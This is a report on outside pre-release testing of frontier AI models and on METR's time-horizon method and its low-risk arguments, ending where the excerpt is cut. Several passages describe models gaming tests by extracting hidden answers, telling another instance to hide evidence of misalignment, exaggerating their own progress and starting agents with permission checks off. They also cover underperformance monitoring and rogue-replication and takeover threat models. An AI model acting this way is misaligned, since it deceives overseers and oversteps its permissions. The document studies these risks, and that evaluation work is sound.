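| Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier Design | – | – | – | Its name, in Anthropic's announcement |
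| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Biological capabilities | 2 to 9 April | – | Results in the system card |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber safeguards | – | – | A section in OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | Deception, including deliberate underperformance | – | – | Results in the system card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode | – | – | – | Their names, in Google's announcement |

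For Opus 5.5, METR's work covers one of the five risk areas. Frontier Design may have covered another, and Anthropic used the word "including" in its announcement, so there may have been other testers. But in the system card's summary of its findings on biology and cyberattack, Anthropic refers to its own evaluations and mentions external testing only for AI research. Some of the less favourable results therefore have no obvious outside check. For example, when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

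The outside testers of GPT-5.5 covered biology, cyber safeguards and deception, so their tests hardly overlap with those of Opus 5.5. Comparing the two sets of tests therefore cannot show which model is safer. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro named four outside testers but gave no results from them. Gemini 3 Pro is the oldest of the three models, so Google may have changed its practice since. METR has not supplied the missing results, as the list of evaluation reports in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes no Google model.

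Coverage also changes between releases from the same company. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, included sections on outside tests by the UK institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. The card for Opus 5 in July included the UK institute's cyberattack tests. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relays a Financial Times report that Mythos 5.1, in September, was the first model for which Anthropic bypassed the institute, and that only US vetting organisations had access. The omission was odd because the institute specialises in cybersecurity and the life sciences, the two areas Mythos 5.1 was designed for. By November the institute was testing Anthropic's models again. Mowshowitz discusses its tests, which appear in the alignment part of the Mythos 5.2 card.

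### What evaluators say they did not assess

METR lists the limits of its evaluations openly. Three of its reports contain these exclusions:

- **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).** METR did not assess the model's alignment, misuse, persuasive abilities, the effects of widespread use in society, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It also left out general sabotage inside an AI lab, although it had assessed this for GPT-5.
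- **GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026).** METR focused on capabilities rather than alignment.
- **Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).** METR did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, or to verify whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its own policies.

METR said in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it saw capability as a more important limit than alignment on catastrophic loss of control for current models. A model that lacks the skills to escape or take over AI research cannot do either, whatever its intentions. This argument is sound as long as tests can show that a model's abilities fall well short of what those actions require. It is weaker when evaluators cannot find the upper limit of a model's abilities, as happened with Mythos 5 in the same month. METR expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

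METR dropped lab sabotage for more practical reasons. The longer it worked on the problem, the harder it was to decide which kinds of sabotage to include. It also thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on some assumptions that it did not test. OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that the model could not perform security-critical work at OpenAI without some human oversight. METR published summaries of these statements and noted that it had not verified them. If one of them were wrong, METR's software tasks would probably not have revealed it.

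In its system card, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing was "consistent with this determination". METR did not set out to check Anthropic's threshold, and its testing could be consistent with the conclusion simply by finding nothing to contradict it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR went further and said it did not believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Readers can treat only the GPT-5.6 Sol result as an outside opinion on a company's threshold.

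### What outsiders rarely test before release

Few outside tests before release have an agent work for days. METR judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects that span several weeks, but it did not test the model on a project of that length. It based this judgment on the 38 software tasks, a more open-ended research task, general trends and a little information from Anthropic.

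The clearest partial exception is Andon Labs, which tested Opus 4.6 before release. It is best known for Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Each run involves many connected decisions, so early mistakes can affect later ones, but the simulation is much simpler than the world a real business faces. Anthropic has also started to test longer behaviour itself. For Opus 5.5, it extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and acknowledged that the tests still had limits.

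Third-party tests of persistent memory, the notes or files an agent keeps from one session to the next, are even harder to find. If an agent saves a malicious instruction or a false belief about what its user allows, the mistake may affect its work for weeks. Evaluators start each attempt afresh so that they can compare attempts fairly, but this also removes the errors carried over from earlier sessions that they would need to study. METR came closest with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it tried a scaffold with automatic compaction, but this tests memory only within one task and does not show how an agent will use notes it saved in an earlier session.

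Most published outside tests also study one agent at a time. Companies increasingly run many together, and some kinds of misbehaviour need at least two agents, so a single-agent test cannot produce them. For example, the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

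Evaluators seldom test the finished product. They usually connect to a model through an API and supply their own scaffold, while customers use an application that includes tools, permissions, integrations and monitoring. Safeguard tests are a partial exception, since they are most useful when the filters match the ones users will face. Developers do not always test the full product either. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, its coding product, and on tasks that involved operating a computer, but without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

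The difference between model and product can change a result in either direction. In the 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools, so a smoother product might have helped them more. METR, by contrast, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly worse in Codex, the product OpenAI had designed it for, than in METR's own scaffold. METR suspected that Codex suited a different style of work from METR's test tasks. METR's standard tests had probably not underestimated the model on those tasks, but they covered little of the work that people would use Codex for.

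## Measuring how long a task a model can complete

METR summarises a model's scores on a mixed set of programming tasks as a single figure, the 50% time horizon. The figure is given in hours of human work, so people who know nothing about the tasks can follow it. But it is easy to misread, because it comes from a fitted curve and can change a good deal when METR changes the tasks or the scoring rules.

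### From human timings to a curve

METR estimates how long a task is by timing people who complete it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which keeps one slow worker from raising the figure too much. If one person finished in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean would be four hours (the square root of two times eight), while the ordinary average would be five. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

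Next, METR staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the agent and fix obvious problems. They then launch six independent attempts at each task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time for each attempt. Software grades the results. METR searches the transcripts for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones. The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repair, so METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. That would take up most of the access periods METR has had with unreleased models.

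The last step is statistical. METR relates the agent's success to the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time a skilled human needs for the task.
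- p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task of that length.
- h is the 50% time horizon, in the same units as t.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h − log₂ t counts how many times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon.

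When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the formula gives one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. METR then finds the 80% time horizon, which is the task length where the same curve crosses 80%.

An agent will usually fail some tasks well below its time horizon and complete some well above it, so Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes METR's data, is misleading when it describes a model's figure as based on the longest task the model can complete. Tasks of similar length also differ in how reliably a model completes them, so a 50% horizon does not mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on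 about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

### A worked example

In November 2025, METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks and estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Each attempt could use up to 32 million tokens, the largest budget METR had ever allowed. Tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference, so the token limit probably did not hold the score down.

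Those two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. A 30-minute task is log₂(162/30), or 2.43, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Dividing 1.386 by 2.43 gives a slope β of 0.57. Putting that slope back into the formula gives the success rate for any other length of task:

| Time a skilled human needs | Success rate on the curve |
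|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 11 minutes | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |

The curve falls slowly, so it still gives a model with a horizon under three hours a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task. METR had two tasks of about that length, which people scored by hand. One was to write a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and the other was to build a text-based adventure game to a specification. The model failed all five attempts at each task, counting attempts by an earlier checkpoint. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in six. The failures are therefore compatible with the curve but do little to confirm it.

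The table's 99% horizon of 36 seconds is extrapolated rather than measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. After reviewing failed runs, METR identified 7 of the 170 tasks as problematic, for instance because they assumed tools that the agent did not have. If those faults make success impossible, even a perfect agent would score only about 96% on the suite.

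The slope still shows that success improves only gradually as tasks get shorter, so this model would fail about one in five half-hour tasks despite its 50% horizon of nearly three hours. That failure rate matters more than the 50% horizon to people deciding whether to leave an agent unattended, especially if the agent will do many such tasks in a row.

It remains uncertain how gradual the improvement is. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon runs from 9 to 80 minutes. If the 50% horizon is held at 162 minutes, an 80% horizon of 9 minutes gives a predicted success rate of 28% on a 20-hour task and a 99% horizon of under a second. An 80% horizon of 80 minutes gives a predicted success rate of 2% and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. This exaggerates the spread somewhat, because the two horizons tend to rise and fall together, but it shows how weakly two points on a curve constrain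 its far ends.

The curve's shape also depends on an assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the flat stretch lies directly below the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, where the standard curve predicts that results steadily improve as tasks get shorter. Shortening a job from half an hour to five minutes may therefore reduce the chance of failure by less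 than the table suggests.

### The task suite and its ceiling

The 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. RE-Bench contains advanced AI research problems, and SWAA contains short software tasks, mainly useful for testing models from before 2023. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks in the original version took people between one second and 16 hours.

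METR also checked how long a time horizon this suite could measure, using a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR warned that these figures were too high for any real agent, because the composite takes the luckiest result on every task and may include runs with cheating. Even so, models were only a few months away from reaching the same range.

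In January 2026, METR released a larger task suite, described in its *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The longest tasks have the most influence on a strong model's horizon, so uncertainty in these estimates affects the newest models' results most.

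The change of suite altered the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Old suite, minutes (95% interval) | New suite, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

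METR had also moved to different testing software, but it attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimates mostly fall inside the old intervals, but this is as much because the intervals are wide as because the method is stable. Comparisons between models also changed, although they should be more reliable than the horizons themselves because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects every model. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one.

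The trend changed less. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar view by examining the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tested, but horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual workers typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes could then be as short as 70 minutes or as long as a little over six hours.

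Some errors in the human times have a predictable direction. METR counts only successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look easier than it was. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR's workers start each task without prior context, and METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert who does similar work every day. The horizons would be shorter if they were based on the time taken by someone who already knows the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

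By February 2026, models were already reaching the top of the new suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She called the suite nearly saturated and advised against taking the number literally. When a model completes almost every task, its estimated horizon depends on the few long ones it still fails, so changing the results on a couple of tasks can change the estimate a lot.

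In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published results, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Any horizon above 16 hours from that suite is best read as evidence that the model's abilities exceeded what the suite could measure.

### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

The next month, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and had to decide how to handle its frequent cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public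 model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

The horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

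METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is reasonable for a model that cheats occasionally, and it made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's reviewers found 14 real cases of cheating in 385 runs, and counting cheating as success would have raised that model's time horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

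Each way of scoring cheating measures something different, and none measures the model's ability to do the work. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed tasks honestly. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task properly, so the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer without doing the work. That takes some skill, and the ability to extract hidden code from a test environment may be worrying, but it cannot be expressed in hours of software engineering.

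Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding attempts also makes the remaining sample less representative, since the tasks on which a model cheats are unlikely to be a random selection. They may be the ones it finds hardest, or the ones with the weakest security.

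METR thinks that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats. Another evaluator could therefore give the same model slightly different instructions, apply METR's standard rule and get a substantially different horizon. Publishing a single figure would hide this, so METR was right to publish all three estimates and say that it trusted none of them.

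Because the independent measurement had failed, METR relied more heavily on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. That conclusion may well be correct, but it depends on the developer's numbers and on the assumption that this model had not departed from the trend.

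### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its next major revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the rest of the title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the revision added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, for which software cannot simply check the answer.

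Progress on the longer tasks continued at about the previous rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, these models would still fail about half of such tasks.

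Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. This sounds like the same kind of work as the conceptual-argument task that METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but thought much more work was needed.

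One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer immediately. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm and experts may disagree about it. Time-horizon tasks also need automatic grading, so they over-represent the kind of work that training improves most. METR's earlier results therefore probably overstated models' overall research ability. The judgement tasks help correct this, but there are only a handful of them, graded by one organisation's staff, so they cannot establish how large the gap is.

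Measurement is getting harder partly because human time is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The tasks also might not stay hard for long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, then by spring they could complete even the longest tasks in a suite that goes up to twice the length today's best models can manage.

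Evaluators can save money by estimating human times instead of measuring them, as METR did for most of its long tasks in January. But this makes the unit less meaningful, because a "40-hour task" is then one that somebody believes would take 40 hours. Judgement tasks add a different expense because experts must grade every attempt. They could be a poor fit for a predeployment test of ten working days because the experts would have to be available at the right time.

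In October, Fithian recommended that evaluators publish time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which show whether the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. METR's November update includes such diagnostics. They matter more for longer tasks, because there are fewer long tasks and a single unusual one can look like a trend.

### What a time horizon leaves out

The tasks would be tidier than most work even if the human times were perfect and the model were honest. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, so that a stranger can start immediately and software can check the result. Real projects depend on old conversations, unwritten habits and other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

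A horizon measured on one kind of task may not carry over to another. METR noted in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when the best horizons were about an hour, METR also found that AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no increase in productivity, even on short tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these examples are weak evidence of how today's agents would perform.

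The companies' own data point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from internal work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that forecasters had estimated from a separate index of benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare extrapolations with results on different work under different scoring. But a gap that large is hard to attribute entirely to those differences, and it fits METR's findings about messy tasks.

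An agent's speed matters most for predicting its long-running behaviour. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they type faster, look up less and often write working code at the first attempt. An agent working at eight times human speed finishes a task that takes a person 40 hours in five, so an evaluator may truthfully report a horizon of one working week without having watched any agent run overnight.

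METR's definition of a task also excludes much of what always-on agents do. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but under it the hourly code-checking helper in OpenAI's Astra simulation would count as repeating a short task, however many months it ran.

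A successful score also does not measure side effects, such as the out-of-scope actions in the UK institute's tests of Mythos 5. METR's reviewers look for cheating, but an agent could pass their check after deleting unrelated files or giving itself more access than the task required.

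## How evaluators move from test results to a risk judgement

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can finish. To judge risk from this, an evaluator also has to explain what a catastrophe would require and why the model falls short of those requirements. METR made this argument at length for two OpenAI models in 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its 2026 assessments of Anthropic's models are shorter and less certain, partly because METR could no longer find the limit of the models' abilities with its tests.

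### The argument for low risk

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two threat models, or accounts of how serious harm might occur. In the first, AI automates AI research, making researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causing a rapid rise in AI capabilities. In the second, called "rogue replication", AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run without human help, and avoid shutdown. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely while models can do neither.

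Both could happen inside a company before it releases a model. METR therefore asked what OpenAI might build over the following six months, as well as what it was about to release. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's measured ability is on trend, and nothing about its design, training or permissions makes it dangerous in a new way.
2. If the trend continues for six months, OpenAI's best model will still have a 50% time horizon below 20 hours.
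3. Agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, so the projected horizon is a rough ceiling on their practical ability.
4. Automating AI research or replicating without permission would take more ability than that.
5. The risk of a takeover by OpenAI's on-trend models in those six months is therefore very low.

The GPT-5 argument was similar, but it covered "further incremental development" instead of a fixed period. METR defined this as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. On the task suite METR used then, that improvement lengthened the time horizon by a little under half, so the conclusion would have covered models with time horizons of up to about three hours and 20 minutes. METR later recognised that defining future development by how capable the resulting models are risks being circular. The six-month version is better because anyone can check it when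 the date arrives.

The evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend is reasonable but imprecise. Its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the predictions of two trends, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. But the confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, more than two doublings, so quite different results could also have been judged on trend. The comparison with GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes is more reliable because both models attempted the same tasks and their estimates share much of the error. Other benchmark scores from OpenAI also suggested a mild improvement.

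METR had little time to obtain this evidence. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

### Projecting six months ahead

METR made its projection with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the existing data and repeating the calculation on each. METR's version was hierarchical, which means that it resampled at more than one level, such as tasks and then attempts at each task. The calculation had three steps:

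1. From each new sample, METR estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown and what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was.
2. It extended that growth into the future, starting 60 days earlier than the model's actual date. This allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for two months.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only one sample in 40 exceeded.

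This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of calculating it would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its working upper limit.

The projection left a fairly cautious margin for ordinary error. The projected horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes is about five times the model's measured horizon. Counting from the earlier starting date, the horizon would have to double roughly every three months to reach that level by the end of April. If the model's true horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of METR's confidence interval, doubling every six months would be enough to reach it. The 60-day shift alone adds about 40% to the projected horizon if horizons double every four months.

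However, the percentile reflects only the uncertainty in METR's data and fitted trend. It does not include the chance of an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, which METR said it could not rule out. METR had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

To explain why a horizon below 20 hours would be low enough, METR gave examples of tasks it estimated would take an expert longer. These included rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and setting up a language-model service that keeps running when hardware fails. On-trend agents would probably fail such tasks more than half the time. METR also expected these agents' 80% horizon to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, so they would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

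Unreliable agents need supervision, which limits how much they can speed up research. If checking code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, an engineer can work at most ten times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. METR thinks detailed review takes longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation with very little oversight. This argument is convincing for a company that reviews its code carefully. A company could remove the limit by reviewing less, but more mistakes would get through.

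Rogue replication requires reliability for a different reason. Police and fraud-prevention teams would be actively trying to stop the agent, and METR expected that staying hidden from them would require much more complex and reliable work than its benchmark tasks.

METR did not say how long a time horizon would be enough for either threat. Twenty hours was the top of its projection, so its argument does not cover models with longer horizons, though such models are not necessarily dangerous.

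### What later measurements showed

By METR's standard scoring, the projection seems to have held for OpenAI's models. METR added GPT-5.4 to its published results on 10 April 2026. An AI-generated news article credited to Smith gives the model's time horizon as about 5.7 hours when attempts to game the tests count as failures, which is less than half the projected upper bound. The article wrongly describes a time horizon as how long a model can operate by itself, which is a reason for some caution about its figure.

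METR's measurements changed after the projection was made. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A projection made on the new suite would probably have been higher, so GPT-5.4 would have fallen even further below it.

This is still a weak test, because many poor projections would also have set an upper bound above this one model's result. The bound was also meant to cover models that OpenAI had not released, and no horizons for those are public. METR's results page also did not include a figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April.

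GPT-5.6 Sol came out in late June, about two months after the projection's date. Extending the projected bound to late June would give roughly 19 to 21 hours, depending on whether horizons doubled every four months or every three. METR's estimates for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Because these estimates fall on both sides of the extended bound, they do not properly test the projection.

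METR projected only OpenAI's progress, so Anthropic's models need separate treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in March. The interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. If METR had applied the same limit to the whole industry, Mythos Preview would probably have exceeded it a month early.

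The size of the jump is less certain. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's gain on an index of many benchmarks into 2.86 doublings in two months, which implies a horizon of 87 hours. That figure extrapolates well beyond what METR's tasks could measure. But Anthropic also treats the jump as real, and describes it as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line without permanently speeding up progress.

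A single one-time jump can make a six-month projection wrong. Mythos Preview shows that a leading company could depart from the trend within the period METR had chosen, although it does not show that METR was wrong about OpenAI. The argument therefore depended heavily on the condition "if trends hold".

### The statements METR relied on

An outsider who tests a model for two weeks cannot know how the developer trained it or what the model does inside the company. METR first asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading. It used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table summarises OpenAI's statements as METR published them, and what would follow if they were false.

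| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | If the statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The measured horizon may be too low, and the model's written reasoning is poor evidence that it was trying |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured abilities fitted the increase in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | The claim that the model is on trend loses important support |
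| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results, and OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | The measured horizon is only a lower limit, so the projection starts too low |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and allowed no security-critical work without some human oversight | The projection survives, but low takeover risk no longer follows |
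| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | Confidential information | The projection may exceed 20 hours |

METR had not verified any of these statements and assumed that they were true. It sent the questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later.

The table includes sabotage because a model could do serious damage without automating research or replicating. For example, a model that helps evaluate its successors might hide their faults, and it could do so with a time horizon well below 20 hours. The statement about oversight therefore addresses a risk that none of the capability scores in METR's argument could rule out.

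The ceiling also depends on how far ahead OpenAI's internal models were. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything about this lead, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. If horizons double every four months, a lead of about 130 days would have put the projection above 20 hours. Readers cannot check whether the actual lead was shorter than that.

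METR tested some of the assumptions indirectly. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. An automated monitor flagged seven, but METR's reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had detected 79% of artificial examples in an earlier dataset. But the lack of such signs is reassuring only if the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning, and METR relied on OpenAI's word that training had not discouraged accurate reporting.

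The main danger in OpenAI's written answers is probably ignorance rather than deliberate lies. Several answers cover only what OpenAI knew, and a company that has not looked for a better way to use its model can truthfully say that it knows of none. A lie seems less likely because it would be embarrassing if it came out, and many employees might know that the answer was false.

### Benchmarks and messy work

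The premise that agents do worse in real settings had good support in 2025. METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. It reported that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. METR then gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

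The review result is the more useful of the two for judging benchmarks. Project maintainers also care about things that automated tests may not measure, such as whether other people can understand the code. A model can therefore score well on automatically graded tasks and still leave a lot of work for people.

The gap between benchmarks and real work has probably narrowed since then. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI tools had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports may be too high, since the developers in the trial had been wrong even about the direction of the effect. Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold, while the company put the effect on its overall progress below twofold. METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains,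 which even at face value are well short of tenfold.

An agent can also do better in real use than in tests, because a company can give it several attempts, a larger budget than METR's tests allow and a colleague who steps in when it gets stuck. Benchmark scores are therefore not a guaranteed upper limit on practical ability, though in 2025 they were a reasonable rough one.

Evidence that a model's abilities are limited does not show that it will behave safely. To support its claim that Mythos 5.1 could not replace researchers, Anthropic listed the faults it saw when its staff used the model. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, ignored key instructions and exaggerated how much it had finished. The largest group of reckless actions involved destroying its own work, and in very rare cases it started helper agents with permission checks turned off.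 These faults are reassuring in an argument about capability because they show that the model still needs supervision, but they are a concern for anyone who plans to leave it running for a week.

### How the argument changed in 2026

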